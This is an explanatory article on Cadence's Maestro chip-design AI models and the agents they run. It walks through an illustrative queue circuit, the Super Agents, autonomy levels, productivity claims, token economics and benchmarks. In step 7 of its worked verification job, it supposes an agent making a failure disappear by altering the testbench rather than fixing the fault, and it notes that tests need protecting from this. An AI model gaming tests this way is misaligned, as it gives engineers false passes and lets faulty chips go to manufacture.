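# Cadence Maestro: AI models trained to run chip design agents

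## What Cadence announced in October 2026

Cadence Maestro is a portfolio of AI models for designing computer chips and the electronic systems around them. Cadence Design Systems, one of the main makers of chip design software, announced it on 26 October 2026. The models run inside the company's design agents, programs that plan engineering work and operate the design software to carry it out. Cadence reported that early trials produced results up to 30% better than those of a general-purpose AI model, with up to five times the "token efficiency", roughly the useful work done per unit of text that a model processes. Select customers were to receive the first models in the fourth quarter of 2026. Cadence has published little about how it built or tested the models.

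### Cadence and its market

Cadence is based in San Jose, California, and its chief executive is Anirudh Devgan. A company profile attached to an earlier Cadence release lists 12,700 employees and revenue of $4.641 billion for 2024. In *Cadence Reports Third Quarter 2026 Financial Results*, published by Design & Reuse, the company forecast revenue of about $6.4 billion for 2026.

Cadence's core business is electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design, check and lay out chips. It does not manufacture chips itself. It also sells ready-made circuit blocks, special hardware for testing designs before the chips are made, and software for circuit boards, packages and whole systems. It calls this last group system design automation (SDA).

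Cadence's main rivals are Synopsys and Siemens, and all three now sell AI agents. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, a survey for the technology site Tom's Hardware, describes their agents as largely built on Nvidia's software and still dependent on the older design tools. On 30 September, the day the survey came out, Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement to develop a model called GPT-Synopsys. Cadence announced Maestro less than four weeks later. Chip design agents were no longer new by then, but Cadence added a set of models it had trained for the job.

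### How a chip gets from an idea to a factory

A small circuit can illustrate the route. Suppose a chip's sensor interface produces data in bursts, while its radio sends the data out at a steady pace. The designers need a queue between the two that can hold eight bytes and release them in the order they arrived.

The work begins with a specification, usually a prose document with tables and diagrams. For the queue, it might require that a signal named `full` switch on when eight bytes are waiting, that the queue ignore writes while `full` is on, and that the circuit work at a billion clock ticks per second.

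An engineer then describes the queue as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), usually in Verilog or its successor, SystemVerilog. Registers are small memories that can take a new value at each tick of the chip's clock. RTL code defines what each register will hold after the next tick, given the current values of the registers and inputs. One line of the queue's code might be `if (write && !full) mem[wptr] <= data;`. This line stores the incoming byte at the write pointer's position if another circuit signals a write and the queue has room. Other lines advance the pointer, handle reading, and count the waiting bytes.

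The next step is verification, which means checking that the design meets its specification. An easy mistake with a queue is to write one line of code that adds one to the count when a byte comes in, and a later line that subtracts one when a byte goes out. If both happen at the same tick, the count should stay the same, but in Verilog the later of two such assignments overrides the earlier one, so the count drops by one. From then on, when eight bytes are waiting, the count is seven, `full` stays off, and the next write destroys a byte that the radio has not yet sent.

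To catch such errors, engineers write a testbench, which is code that feeds inputs to a simulated design and checks the outputs. A testbench that writes eight bytes and then reads eight bytes will pass the faulty queue, because it never reads and writes at the same tick. One that mixes reads and writes at random, and compares every outgoing byte with its own list, will soon expose the fault. Engineers can also use formal verification, in which a tool tries to prove mathematically that no sequence of inputs can break a given rule.

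Once the code passes, a synthesis tool translates it into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library made for the factory's process. The queue needs 74 one-bit registers: 64 for its eight bytes, six for the two pointers (one for writing, one for reading) and four for the count. It also needs gates to do the adding and comparing.

Placement gives each gate a position on the silicon, and routing connects the gates with metal wires in several layers. At a billion ticks per second, a signal has one nanosecond to leave a register, pass through the gates and wires between them, and settle at the next register. If some path in the queue is too slow, the tool can move gates closer together or replace them with stronger ones, which take up more space and draw more power. Engineers usually judge a layout by its power, performance and area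 (PPA), and improving one often worsens another.

Signoff is the last set of checks before manufacture. Tools confirm that signals arrive on time whether the chip is hot or cold, that the wires meet the factory's width and spacing rules, and that the layout still matches the netlist. The design team then sends the layout to the factory, a step called tapeout. After that, a mistake like the miscounting queue is very expensive to fix, because the correction can require new manufacturing masks and delay the chip by months.

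Real chips contain many such blocks, most of them far more intricate than this one, and engineers rarely move straight through the stages. A slow path in the layout may force a change in the RTL, which they then have to verify again. Much of the job is reading the tool's report, changing the code or a setting, and running the tool again. Cadence hopes to automate this work. EMSNow's *Cadence introduces AuraStack AI Super Agent*, the launch text for Cadence's circuit board and package agent, describes the aim as a move away from "manual iteration".

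### The AI terms

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can write Verilog because its training text contained Verilog. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are fragments of about a word or less, and vendors usually charge by the token. The line of queue code quoted above is perhaps fifteen tokens, while the log of a long simulation can run to millions.

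Post-training is further training of a model that already has general abilities. It may use chosen examples, such as good RTL paired with the specification it implements, or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the surrounding program runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. To fix the faulty queue, an agent could run the simulator, find the mismatched byte in the log, correct the line that keeps the count, and run the test again.

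Cadence's material also refers repeatedly to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. A company can therefore use an open-weight model as the starting point for its own.

### What is in the portfolio

Cadence launched its ChipStack agents in February 2026, before Maestro. They could run on general models from other companies, and the launch text in EMSNow's *Cadence Releases ChipStack AI Super Agent* lists Nvidia's open Nemotron models and OpenAI's GPT models as examples. Maestro adds specialized models. The press release, reproduced in Design & Reuse's *Cadence Introduces Maestro, a Domain-Specialized AI Model Portfolio*, divides the portfolio into three parts.

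The first consists of post-trained large language models, which are general models trained further for chip and system design. RTL, testbenches, tool commands and error reports are all text, so the possible uses of such models are fairly clear.

Cadence calls the second part "trained decision models" and does not define the term in its description of the portfolio. A reasonable guess is that these models choose among options instead of writing text as a language model does. For the queue, such a model might pick which of several placement settings to try next. Cadence already sold optimization software of roughly this kind, called Cerebrus, but has not said whether the decision models are related to it.

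The third part is "self-improving agent skills". In the AI industry, a skill usually means a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for relevant tasks. One skill might explain how to trace a failed test back to the responsible line of RTL. If Cadence uses the word this way, the skills are not models, even though it markets them as part of a portfolio of models, and they could improve without any change to a model's parameters.

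Cadence says its agents use Maestro alongside frontier and open-weight models, in the cloud or on the customer's own computers. The release names four of these agents, which Cadence calls AI Super Agents: AuraStack, ChipStack, InnoStack and ViraStack. A company diagram that accompanies Downing (2026), *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*, shows five agents, with Maestro as a new layer in the stack along with Cadence's existing data platform, JedAI. Customers can also post-train the Maestro models on their own designs and data.

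Nvidia is the technology partner in the announcement. Tim Costa, who runs Nvidia's industrial and computational engineering business, said the company contributed Nemotron, OpenShell and engineering expertise. OpenShell is Nvidia's software for running agents securely. Its integration into Maestro seems to have been unfinished in October; according to EconoTimes' *Cadence Introduces Maestro Chip-Design AI With On-Premises Option* (2026), Cadence was still working on it. The partnership is not exclusive, since Nvidia's software also underlies much of what Cadence's two main rivals offer.

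Cadence bases its two headline figures on what it calls initial results. In the body of the release, it reports an improvement of up to 30% in "quality of results" and up to five times greater token efficiency, both against "a general-purpose foundation model" (a foundation model is a large model trained for broad use). Both figures are therefore best results rather than typical ones. The summary at the top of the release has the plural "models", so it is unclear whether Cadence compared Maestro with one model or several. In the results it published for investors the same day, Cadence kept "up to" before the 30% but dropped it before the 5X. The body of the release has the most careful wording of the three.

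Cadence credits both gains to a training environment in which its design tools evaluate what the models and agents produce. It also describes the result as "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that has a much broader meaning elsewhere in AI.

### What Cadence did not disclose

The gaps are considerable. As EconoTimes reported on the day of the announcement, Cadence did not specify:

- the tasks on which it tested the models
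- the method of testing
- the general-purpose model that it used for comparison
- the number of models in the first release
- the price
- a date for availability beyond the early-access group

Cadence has also not disclosed how large the models are or which base model each one started from. A language model's size is its number of parameters, which largely determines what hardware a customer needs to run it. Cadence says only that the portfolio has "multiple model sizes and architectures". A base model is the general model from which a specialized one is developed. Nemotron is an obvious candidate, because EconoTimes counts it among the models in the portfolio and Costa spoke of Nvidia bringing it to Maestro's specialized models. But Nemotron is a family of models of different sizes, and Cadence has not publicly said which of them, if any, it used for a particular Maestro model. Cadence may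 also have used other base models.

Some of these omissions are normal for a product that few people can buy yet, since a company may well set its prices after the first trials. Cadence has less excuse for not naming the comparison model, because it must have known which model it used when it calculated the figures. General-purpose models differ enormously in ability and in how much text they produce to reach an answer, so a 30% gain would be impressive over the best of them but might not be over a small or dated one.

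### What the customers said

The release includes statements from two customers, and on a quick reading they look like testimonials for Maestro. They are about Cadence's agents.

Socionext, a Japanese company that designs custom chips, is deploying InnoStack in its production design environment. Its chief operating officer, Hisato Yoshida, said the company expects overall productivity gains of up to five times from the agent in physical design, the stage that includes placement and routing. He called Maestro "the next step" towards greater efficiency. Cadence uses the same number in its claim about Maestro, but that claim is about how efficiently the models use tokens, not about design productivity.

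Garima Sharda, vice president of engineering at Silicon Labs, an American maker of low-power wireless chips, said that Verisium Debug had helped engineers find the causes of faults faster during low-power verification. Verisium Debug is a Cadence debugging tool that the engineers used as part of ChipStack. Sharda gave no figure for the improvement. Silicon Labs looks forward to "further benefits" from Maestro.

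Neither Silicon Labs nor Socionext reported any experience with the new models. Only Socionext made the fivefold forecast, but *Cadence представила серію спеціалізованих AI-моделей для проектування чипів Maestro* (2026), in the Ukrainian trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение, combines the two companies' statements so that Silicon Labs appears to share it.

### Whether early access has begun

EconoTimes, Downing and Компьютерное Обозрение all report that the first models were due to reach select customers between October and December 2026. The strongest sign that the rollout had already begun is in Cadence's own results, published on 26 October and reprinted by Design & Reuse. The company listed the launch of Maestro among its business highlights, "with several customer deployments underway".

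This could mean that a few customers were already running Maestro models when the public first heard of them, or equally that Cadence had begun installing the software at sites where nobody was yet using it for design work. Cadence did not name these customers or give any results for them. Cadence also mentions more than 100 active customer engagements in the same document, but that figure covers the AI Super Agents as a whole and does not show how many customers had Maestro.

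By early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed that early access had opened, and no customer appears to have published results with the models. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the quarter still had several weeks left and chip companies seldom discuss their design methods in public. Without customer results, Cadence's own two figures are the only public measurements of how well Maestro works.

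## The design agents that the models run

Publicity for design agents tends to credit "AI" with the whole job, but three different kinds of software share it.

The model proposes text, such as a line of Verilog, a test, or the next command to run. It retains only what the surrounding program includes from earlier calls in the new input text.

The agent software is mostly ordinary code. It splits the goal into tasks, chooses a model for each, runs the commands the models return, and stores the files, test results and a record of failed fixes.

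EDA tools do the computation and checking. A simulator, for example, calculates the value of every register at each clock cycle, and it produces the same result whether a person or an agent started it.

An improvement in any of the three can look like better AI. If an agent starts finding more faults, its model may have become better at writing tests, or the agent software may be running the simulator more often.

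### From AgentStack down to the computers

The company diagram accompanying Downing's article shows, from top to bottom, AgentStack, five Super Agents, the Maestro models, the JedAI data platform and the computers.

Cadence's *Reimagining Chip Design* (2026), a blog post from the company's user conference in April, introduced AgentStack as a "head agent" that directs the Super Agents, gives engineers one terminal to work from, and lets the agents share knowledge. Each Super Agent divides its job among sub-agents, which hand single operations to tool agents that start the EDA tools. For example, a request to verify the eight-byte queue might go from AgentStack to ChipStack, then to a sub-agent for formal verification, and then to a tool agent that runs the formal tool to prove one rule. One model can run all of these agents, with different instructions for each.

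Some of those instructions come from what Cadence calls Native Skills, which are files of prompts on how a model should operate a particular tool and interpret its most detailed logs. The "self-improving agent skills" in the Maestro portfolio are probably similar files.

The Maestro layer gives the Super Agents more models to call. In the press release published by Design & Reuse, Cadence says frontier and open-weight models handle broad language, reasoning and multimodal work, such as reading diagrams, while Maestro supplies chip expertise. Cadence has not published the rules a Super Agent uses to choose among these models.

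JedAI (Joint Enterprise Data and AI) connects the models with a company's design data. According to Cadence's *Understanding Agentic AI and Its Future in Autonomous Design* (2025), customers can run it in the cloud, on their own premises or across both.

The EDA tools are easy to overlook in this stack. Design & Reuse's *Cadence AI Super Agents Enable Nokia to Accelerate Electronic System Design* describes a simpler, three-layer version, with the agents at the top, the tools in the middle and the computers at the bottom.

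### What each Super Agent does

Cadence acquired ChipStack in November 2025 and on 10 February 2026 launched the ChipStack AI Super Agent, which writes and verifies RTL. Matt Graham, who manages verification products at Cadence, described it in SiliconANGLE's *Cadence announces ChipStack 'Super Agent' system for chip design and verification* (2026) as an umbrella over several agents, including ones for verification, debugging and joining blocks into a full chip. In September, Cadence added an agent for generating RTL and improving its power, performance and area early, as announced in Design & Reuse's *Cadence Expands ChipStack AI Super Agent with a New Agent*.

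InnoStack and ViraStack followed in April 2026. InnoStack starts where ChipStack stops and covers synthesis, placement, routing and signoff. If a path in the queue were too slow, InnoStack could try many floorplans and timing settings in parallel and keep the best result.

ViraStack works on analog circuits, such as an amplifier between a sensor and the rest of the chip. These circuits handle continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. ViraStack can draw schematics, write testbenches, tune circuits and adapt existing ones to newer manufacturing processes. Adapting old circuits may be the most useful, because many companies have decades of proven analog designs stored in Virtuoso, Cadence's analog design software.

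AuraStack, which Cadence introduced in July 2026, works on the package that encloses the chip and the circuit board that carries it. It places and routes components and coordinates the analysis of power delivery, heat and electromagnetic effects.

In April, Cadence offered ChipStack for customer deployment but was only in early work with development partners on InnoStack and ViraStack. By late October, Socionext was deploying InnoStack in production and Nokia was deploying AuraStack on its own premises.

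The fifth agent in the diagram is probably for designing 3D chips, which stack several pieces of silicon in one package. The topic tags on Cadence's April post include "3DStack" and "SystemStack" alongside the names of the agents it had announced. Burke and Currier (2026), in *CadenceLIVE 2026*, an analyst report on the same conference, wrote that a full 3D design agent was on Cadence's roadmap but still awaited joint design and testing with customers. AuraStack followed in July and covered boards and packages, which may have been what SystemStack was meant to do. An unreleased 3DStack would also explain why the Maestro press release names only four agents. Cadence has not confirmed this in its written announcements, and the fifth agent could still be SystemStack.

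### The Mental Model

A real chip can have thousands of pages of documentation in addition to the RTL. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so the agent software has to select what to include.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches the documents for passages related to the request and adds them to the model's input. Suppose an agent has to test the queue's `full` signal. A search will find the paragraph about `full`, but it may miss a relevant sentence in the radio's chapter because that sentence doesn't contain the word `full`. The agent needs that sentence to find the counting fault, because it explains that the radio can read from the queue at the same tick as the sensor writes to it.

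ChipStack instead builds a knowledge graph, a network of facts and the relationships between them, which Cadence calls a Mental Model. The graph might record that the queue can hold eight bytes, that the sensor interface writes to it, that the radio reads from it, and that both can act at once. An agent that looks up the queue can then follow one link to the radio's behaviour.

In the Cadence-sponsored paper *Cadence Brings Chip Verification to the Next Level with AI Agents*, Freund (2026) describes how the software builds a shared record of the design from the RTL, specifications, behavioural models and a block diagram. It works out the hierarchy of blocks, their connections and their parameters, adds detail to these, and then infers how the parts relate and what each is for. Cadence's *The Engineering Workforce Multiplier* (2026) gives two reasons for building the record. Language models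 alone, according to the company's research, lack the structured understanding to produce good RTL and testbenches reliably, and a shared record keeps agents that work in parallel consistent with one another.

Freund reports "test correctness" of 42% with RAG and 83% with the Mental Model. It is unclear whether these figures are shares of correct tests, because Freund calls the 42% an "improvement". The paper also does not describe the designs or the language model behind the figures. If they are shares, about one test in six was still wrong with the Mental Model. A wrong test can raise a false alarm or miss a fault.

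Correctness is only part of what makes a test good. Kartik Hegde, who leads Cadence's work on agents, told Burke and Currier that the company measures whether tests make valid assumptions about the design, whether they exercise every feature, and how often they catch planted faults. The queue test that writes eight bytes and then reads eight shows why the last measure is necessary. It makes no false assumption and exercises both ends of the queue, but it misses the counting fault.

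The Mental Model can be wrong, although Cadence calls it a source of "ground truth", because software derives it from documents that may be ambiguous or out of date. Simulation can miss such errors, since ChipStack can use the same Mental Model to write both the RTL and the testbench. For example, the queue's specification requires it to ignore writes while `full` is on. If the Mental Model wrongly makes an exception for ticks at which the radio is also reading, the RTL will accept those writes, the testbench will treat them as correct, and the simulation will pass. Engineers can guard against this by checking the Mental Model first, and SiliconANGLE describes a stage at which they can question it before the automation proceeds. Freund warns that users still have to compare the generated RTL and tests with the intent of the specification.

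### One verification job, step by step

Suppose an engineer gives ChipStack the faulty queue, whose count drops by one whenever a read and a write coincide. The steps below follow the order that Cadence's managers described to SiliconANGLE. The details of the queue are illustrative, and the remarks about specialized models are inference, because Cadence has not disclosed which steps its Maestro models handle.

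1. Reading the specification. AgentStack passes the request to ChipStack, whose software collects the documents, the diagram and the RTL. A model turns them into separate statements about the queue. A general frontier model is probably a good choice here, since the material is mostly prose and pictures.

2. Building the record. The agent software stores the statements in the Mental Model and links them to the neighbouring blocks. A general model will recognize `wptr` as a write pointer, because the name is common. It is less likely to understand a company's private abbreviations, and a model that the company has post-trained on its own designs could do better.

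3. Writing the test plan. A model lists the situations to test: filling the queue, emptying it, writing when it is full, reading when it is empty, and reading and writing together. The last item is the one that will expose the fault. Experience counts for a lot in this step, so a specialized model has a real opening. Freund reports a 20% improvement in test plans from custom models that Cadence had trained on past design work, though without explaining how anyone scored the plans. The paper appeared in March, seven months before Maestro. Cadence was evidently using specialized models already, and some of them may have become part of the new portfolio.

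4. Writing the testbench. A model writes the test with random reads and writes. It also writes assertions, which are rules in code that a tool can check. One might require the count to stay the same whenever the queue accepts a read and a write at the same tick. Assertions may be the best case for specialization, because they use a compact notation that is much rarer in public code than ordinary programming languages. Freund reports that further training raised the validity of assertions more than fivefold, again without a starting figure.

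5. Running the tools. A tool agent starts Xcelium, Cadence's simulator, and Jasper, its formal verification tool. No language model takes part in the computation, so Maestro cannot make either tool faster, although better tests could reduce the number of runs. Jasper needs no random inputs to find this fault. Starting from an empty queue, one write brings the count to one. A read and a write together should leave it there, but the faulty code takes it to zero, and Jasper reports the two-tick sequence as a counterexample.

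6. Reading the failure. The simulator's evidence is less direct. Suppose the first wrong byte comes out at tick 58. The agent has to work backwards: a later write had destroyed the correct byte, the queue accepted that write because `full` was off, `full` was off because the count stood at seven instead of eight, and the count had been wrong since a read and a write coincided at tick 40. The agent software fetches the signal values at each stage, and a model chooses where to look next. A specialized model might find the path in fewer steps and read less of the log on the way.

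7. Proposing a fix. A model replaces the two competing assignments with one, `count <= count + (write && !full) - (read && !empty);`, which leaves the count alone when both operations happen. A general model could manage this easily once it knew the cause. But there is a cheaper way to make the failure disappear, which is to change the testbench so that it never reads and writes together. The simulator would then report a pass. The agent software therefore has to protect the tests from such changes, or an engineer has to review them.

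8. Running the tests again. The agent software applies the fix and has the tools repeat the failed test with the same inputs, along with all the earlier ones. If another test fails, the job goes back to step 6. The loop ends on the tools' results and not on the model's opinion of its own work, but those results cover only the rules and situations that steps 3 and 4 produced.

A specialized model can help most with steps 3, 4 and 6. Mistakes in these steps are also the hardest to notice, since a missing test produces no error message.

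### What "Level 5" means

In February 2026, Graham told SiliconANGLE that fully autonomous chip design was a "moonshot" and that Cadence was taking the first steps. Less than four months later, at the Computex trade show, Cadence (2026) announced that ChipStack had reached "Level-5 autonomy", the top of a five-level scale.

The scale is Cadence's own. The company's 2025 post on agentic AI, which draws on a talk by Cadence Fellow Chuck Alpert, defines the levels roughly as follows:

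1. Optimization AI, which improves a particular design task by trying many options
2. Conversational models, which answer questions and write code
3. Reasoning models, which break a problem into steps and check their output with tools
4. Agents that work together across several tools
5. Autonomy, in which fully coordinated agents also create the RTL and testbenches

Cadence's levels only loosely resemble the levels for self-driving cars, to which Cadence compares them. The levels for cars depend largely on how much of the driving a person must do or supervise. Most of Cadence's levels are kinds of software, and none has a pass mark, such as the share of jobs that an agent must finish without help, so outsiders can't test whether a product has reached Level 5. Buyers also can't compare levels between vendors, because Synopsys has its own five-level scale. According to SemiWiki, that scale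 begins with co-pilots at Level 1, whereas Cadence puts conversational assistants at Level 2.

The June claim is also narrower than Cadence's 2025 definition of Level 5, which combined verification, physical design and analog work. ChipStack does only verification and RTL writing.

Engineers set the goal, and they can watch the agent and intervene, for instance through Slack. Cadence's *The Rise of the Autonomous Engineer* (2026) says that the agents refer critical design decisions to people, who remain involved for oversight and final signoff. Two months earlier, Freund wrote that experienced engineers still decide the chip's architecture, make the trade-offs between power, performance and area, and judge whether the tests cover the right situations.

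"Autonomous" here means that the agent can repeat steps 3 to 8 of the queue job without waiting for a person. This is a substantial change from February, when SiliconANGLE described an engineer involved at every stage, directing the agent as they would a junior colleague. The agent is still far from designing a chip without human engineers. Cadence expected to offer the new capabilities to early-access customers in the second half of 2026. Nvidia describes itself as the first customer, but it is also Cadence's technology partner, so it is not a neutral judge.

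Cadence said that verification cycles at Nvidia could run more than 40 times faster, cutting a typical five-week loop to less than a day. Those figures agree if the five weeks include nights and weekends, since 840 hours divided by 40 is 21 hours. Compared with five 40-hour working weeks, a 21-hour loop is a little under ten times faster. Much of the improvement could therefore come from an agent that works around the clock and runs hundreds of simulations at once, rather than from better engineering decisions. That would still be valuable to a team with a deadline, but it may take as much computing as before, or more.

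The June announcement described some of Nvidia's use of the agents as still to come. By July, Cadence's *The Autonomous Chip-to-System Engineer Has Arrived* (2026) said the five-week job "can now" finish in under a day. Cadence has not said which design this claim refers to, how many faults the agents found, or whether engineers later found others.

### The productivity claims

When Cadence launched ChipStack in February, it advertised "up to 10X productivity improvements" in writing designs and testbenches, planning tests, managing regression runs (repeats of existing tests after a change) and debugging. SiliconANGLE shortened this to a factor of ten. Cadence did not explain how it got this number, but the same release includes a statement from Altera, a maker of programmable chips, that gives a figure close to it. Similar claims accompany the other agents.

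| Agent | Reported gain | Who reported it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipStack | Up to 10 times the productivity | Cadence | RTL, testbenches, test plans, regression runs, debugging |
| ChipStack | Effort down to about a tenth | Altera | Some areas of verification |
| ChipStack | Time down to as little as a quarter | Tenstorrent | Formal verification of three blocks |
| ViraStack | 3 to 10 times the productivity | Unnamed early customers | Analog design |
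| AuraStack | Up to 15 times the speed | Cadence | Board and package design |
| AuraStack | 5 times the speed | Cadence, on Nokia's deployment | Selected design and analysis work |

The ViraStack figure comes from Burke and Currier.

Most of these gains apply to parts of a project, so the gain for the whole project is much smaller. Suppose one area of verification takes 30% of a project's effort and an agent cuts that effort by 90%. The project still needs 73% of the original effort, so overall productivity rises by a factor of about 1.4. Cadence's figures for AuraStack show a similar gap. In GamesBeat's *Cadence introduces AuraStack AI to offload tasks so engineers can design chips*, Cadence vice president Ashutosh Mauskar claimed 15 times higher productivity but only twice as fast a time to market.

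No user appears to have published an independent measurement of any of the four agents. The statements from Altera and Tenstorrent, a designer of AI processors, are in Cadence's own press release. So is one from Qualcomm, which reports encouraging early results but gives no number. Burke and Currier are closer to outside observers, although their firm does business with technology companies that it covers. They were impressed by the figures at Cadence's conference but wrote that the real proof would be production chips designed with the agents.

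Tenstorrent's account is the most informative so far because it gives the size and length of the trial, which covered three important blocks over three months. But "up to 4X" is the best result from a small sample. Tenstorrent also ran the agent on its own hardware and used the statement to promote that hardware.

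## What "30% higher quality" and "5X token efficiency" mean

Cadence reported "up to 30% improvement in quality of results" and "up to 5X greater token efficiency" over a general-purpose foundation model. According to the release published by Design & Reuse, the gains come from the agents and design tools as well as the models. Cadence may therefore have compared two models in the same agent, or it may have compared Maestro inside the full Cadence system with a general model working alone. The second comparison would be far easier to win and would show little about Maestro's own models.

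### What "quality" could measure

Engineers normally use "quality of results" to mean a circuit's power, performance and area (PPA). But Maestro also runs agents that write RTL and tests, and the summary of the release applies the 30% figure to design workflows in general. Cadence could have measured quality differently for each task.

The simplest candidate for "quality" is the share of tasks that a model completes correctly. If a general model passes 50% of them, a relative gain of 30% would bring the share to 65%, while a gain of 30 percentage points would bring it to 80%. Because the share can't exceed 100%, the general model can have passed at most 77% of the tasks if the gain is relative, and at most 70% if it is in percentage points.

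*OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents for physical design, also blurs this distinction. It reports an accuracy improvement of about 20% over its baseline. Scores rose from 60% to 80%, which is 20 percentage points but a relative gain of 33%.

Power and area are physical quantities, so a percentage is easier to interpret, but it still depends on the starting point. A 30% cut in power would be a huge gain over a layout that skilled engineers had already tuned, but it might be unremarkable over a general model's first try. The eight-byte queue needs 64 registers just to hold its data, and no model can remove them, so a rival design would have to be quite wasteful for Maestro to shrink its area by 30%.

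Timing is trickier because engineers measure it as slack, the time to spare when a signal reaches the next register. Negative slack means the signal arrives late. Suppose the slowest path in the queue takes 1.10 nanoseconds and the clock allows 1.00, so the slack is −0.10. A 30% improvement in slack brings it to −0.07, but the path is then less than 3% faster and the queue still fails at its intended speed.

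The usual measure of a set of tests is coverage, the share of a design that the tests exercise. The queue test that writes eight bytes and then reads eight can run every line of the code and still miss the counting fault. Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in larger designs with *DVBench*, a benchmark for verification agents. Their best agent reached at least 90% on all four kinds of coverage in 35 tasks, but its tests caught all ten planted faults in only 25 of those tasks.

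Cadence may also have combined several measures into one score. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CLOSER-Bench*, a proposed test for hardware agents, give zero to any design that fails a required check and score the rest like this:

```
score = exp( − Σ weight × max(0, ln(measured value / target)) )
```

The sum covers quantities such as power, area and delay, and a design that meets every target scores 1. If a layout misses only its power target, by 44%, it scores 0.83 when power has a weight of 0.5 and 0.69 when the weight is 1. Meeting the power target would therefore raise the layout's score by 20% with the lower weight and 44% with the higher one.

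### "Up to" and "initial results"

Cadence has not said how many results the 30% was the best of, and the best result is the one most likely to have benefited from luck. For example, two equally good models might each pass half of their tasks on average. If both are tested on ten kinds of task, with 20 tasks of each kind, the first model's largest lead over the second on any one kind will average about 24 percentage points by chance alone.

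The 30% and the 5X may also come from different tasks. In that case, nobody has seen both gains at once.

The "initial results" may come from a small number of trials, unfinished versions of the models, or tasks that Cadence's engineers had already used during development. The models that customers receive could be better or worse than the ones Cadence measured.

### What a saved token is worth

Cadence has not published its formula for token efficiency. It could have counted tokens per attempt or per successful result. In the second case, the two headline figures overlap. If success rose from 50% to 65%, for example, a model would need to cut its tokens per attempt by a factor of only 3.8 to produce five times as many successes per token.

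Lower token use can come with worse results. In tests by Qian and colleagues, the model GLM 5.3 averaged 1.5 million tokens per task in an agent called OpenCode, about a twelfth of the 17.3 million it averaged in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But only 15% of its testbenches compiled in OpenCode, compared with 72% in Claude Code.

The choice of comparison model matters at least as much. In Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.1 million tokens per task, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.4 million and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 22.5 million. Their success rates were within five percentage points of one another. A model five times as efficient as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would still use about four times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra.

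What a customer cares about is the cost of a result that it can use:

```
cost per accepted result =
    (token cost per attempt + tool cost per attempt) / success rate
```

The division accounts for failed attempts. At a success rate of 50%, the customer pays for two attempts, on average, to get one good result. The amounts in this table are invented:

| Case | Tokens per attempt | Tool time per attempt | Success rate | Cost per accepted result |
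|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | $50 | $200 | 50% | $500 |
| A fifth of the tokens | $10 | $200 | 50% | $420 |
| Higher success rate only | $50 | $200 | 65% | $385 |
| Both gains | $10 | $200 | 65% | $323 |

The fivefold cut in tokens saves only 16%, because most of the money goes on tool time. The higher success rate alone saves 23%, because it reduces the number of tool runs as well as token use. If tokens cost $200 and tools $50 instead, the same cut in tokens would lower the cost from $500 to $180.

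The formula leaves out engineers' time. If someone spends $100 worth of time checking each attempt, the saving from the cheaper tokens falls from 16% to 11%. The formula also overstates how often retries succeed, because failures tend to cluster on the same hard tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that defend software against security flaws, gives each agent four attempts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts. It solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once, but would have solved nearly 99% if every attempt at every task had had the same 67.1% chance of success.

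Nobody appears to have published how the costs of a commercial chip project divide between models and tools, but research on OpenLayout gives some indication of model costs. On ten designs, its agents needed an average of 53 interactions with the design tools to lay out a circuit. Token use ranged from 132,000 for a small serial-port controller to 1.62 million for an AI accelerator with almost 1.5 million cells. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the tokens for the accelerator's entire layout would cost about $8.

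The tools are slow by comparison. Zhou and colleagues needed 18 minutes on a 96-core computer to place and route a small processor with open-source software. For larger jobs, *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may wait days or weeks to learn whether a change improved PPA. A fivefold token saving would probably make little difference to the cost of laying out a large chip. It could matter much more in writing and debugging RTL, where a short simulation takes seconds and the agent may spend most of its budget on reading and writing.

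The money saved also depends on token prices. If a Maestro token costs twice as much as a general model's, a fivefold saving in tokens becomes a 2.5-fold saving in money. If it costs five times as much, there is no saving. Vendors also charge less for cached input, which is text that the model has already processed in an earlier call. Cached input made up about 91% of all tokens in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Suppose a cached token costs a tenth as much as any other. A model that used a fifth of the tokens only because it reread less cached text would then cut the bill by 44%, not 80%.

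### How researchers test chip design models

Cadence has not described its own test, so public benchmarks are the best guide to what general models can already do. Most report the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt.

The two classic benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM, give a model a short description of a circuit and simulate the Verilog it writes. VerilogEval's problems come from HDLBits, a website of practice exercises. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents had reached 94% on such tests. The circuits are small and self-contained, and because much of the material is public, a model may have seen the answers in training. Weak testbenches can also pass faulty code. In June 2026, an agent that Yu and colleagues built around GPT-5.3 scored 100% on both benchmarks within two rounds of corrections. The benchmarks are now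 of little use for comparing strong models.

Nvidia built *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, usually called CVDP, as a harder replacement. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 new problems, and 783 of them passed quality checks. The tasks include writing and modifying RTL, finding faults, and writing testbenches and assertions. A hidden test program scores most of the code. The best model in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 34% of the single-pass coding problems. It passed only 6% of the problems that involved writing the part of a testbench that checks outputs.

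CVDP has weaknesses of its own. Each task comes with only the relevant files, whereas an engineer on a real project has to find them. Published scores also cover different parts of the benchmark. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), for example, covers 302 of the 783 problems, with an average of 43 lines of code. It leaves out 187 partly because scoring them requires Cadence's Xcelium simulator. Cadence has that simulator, but it does not appear to have published a CVDP score for Maestro.

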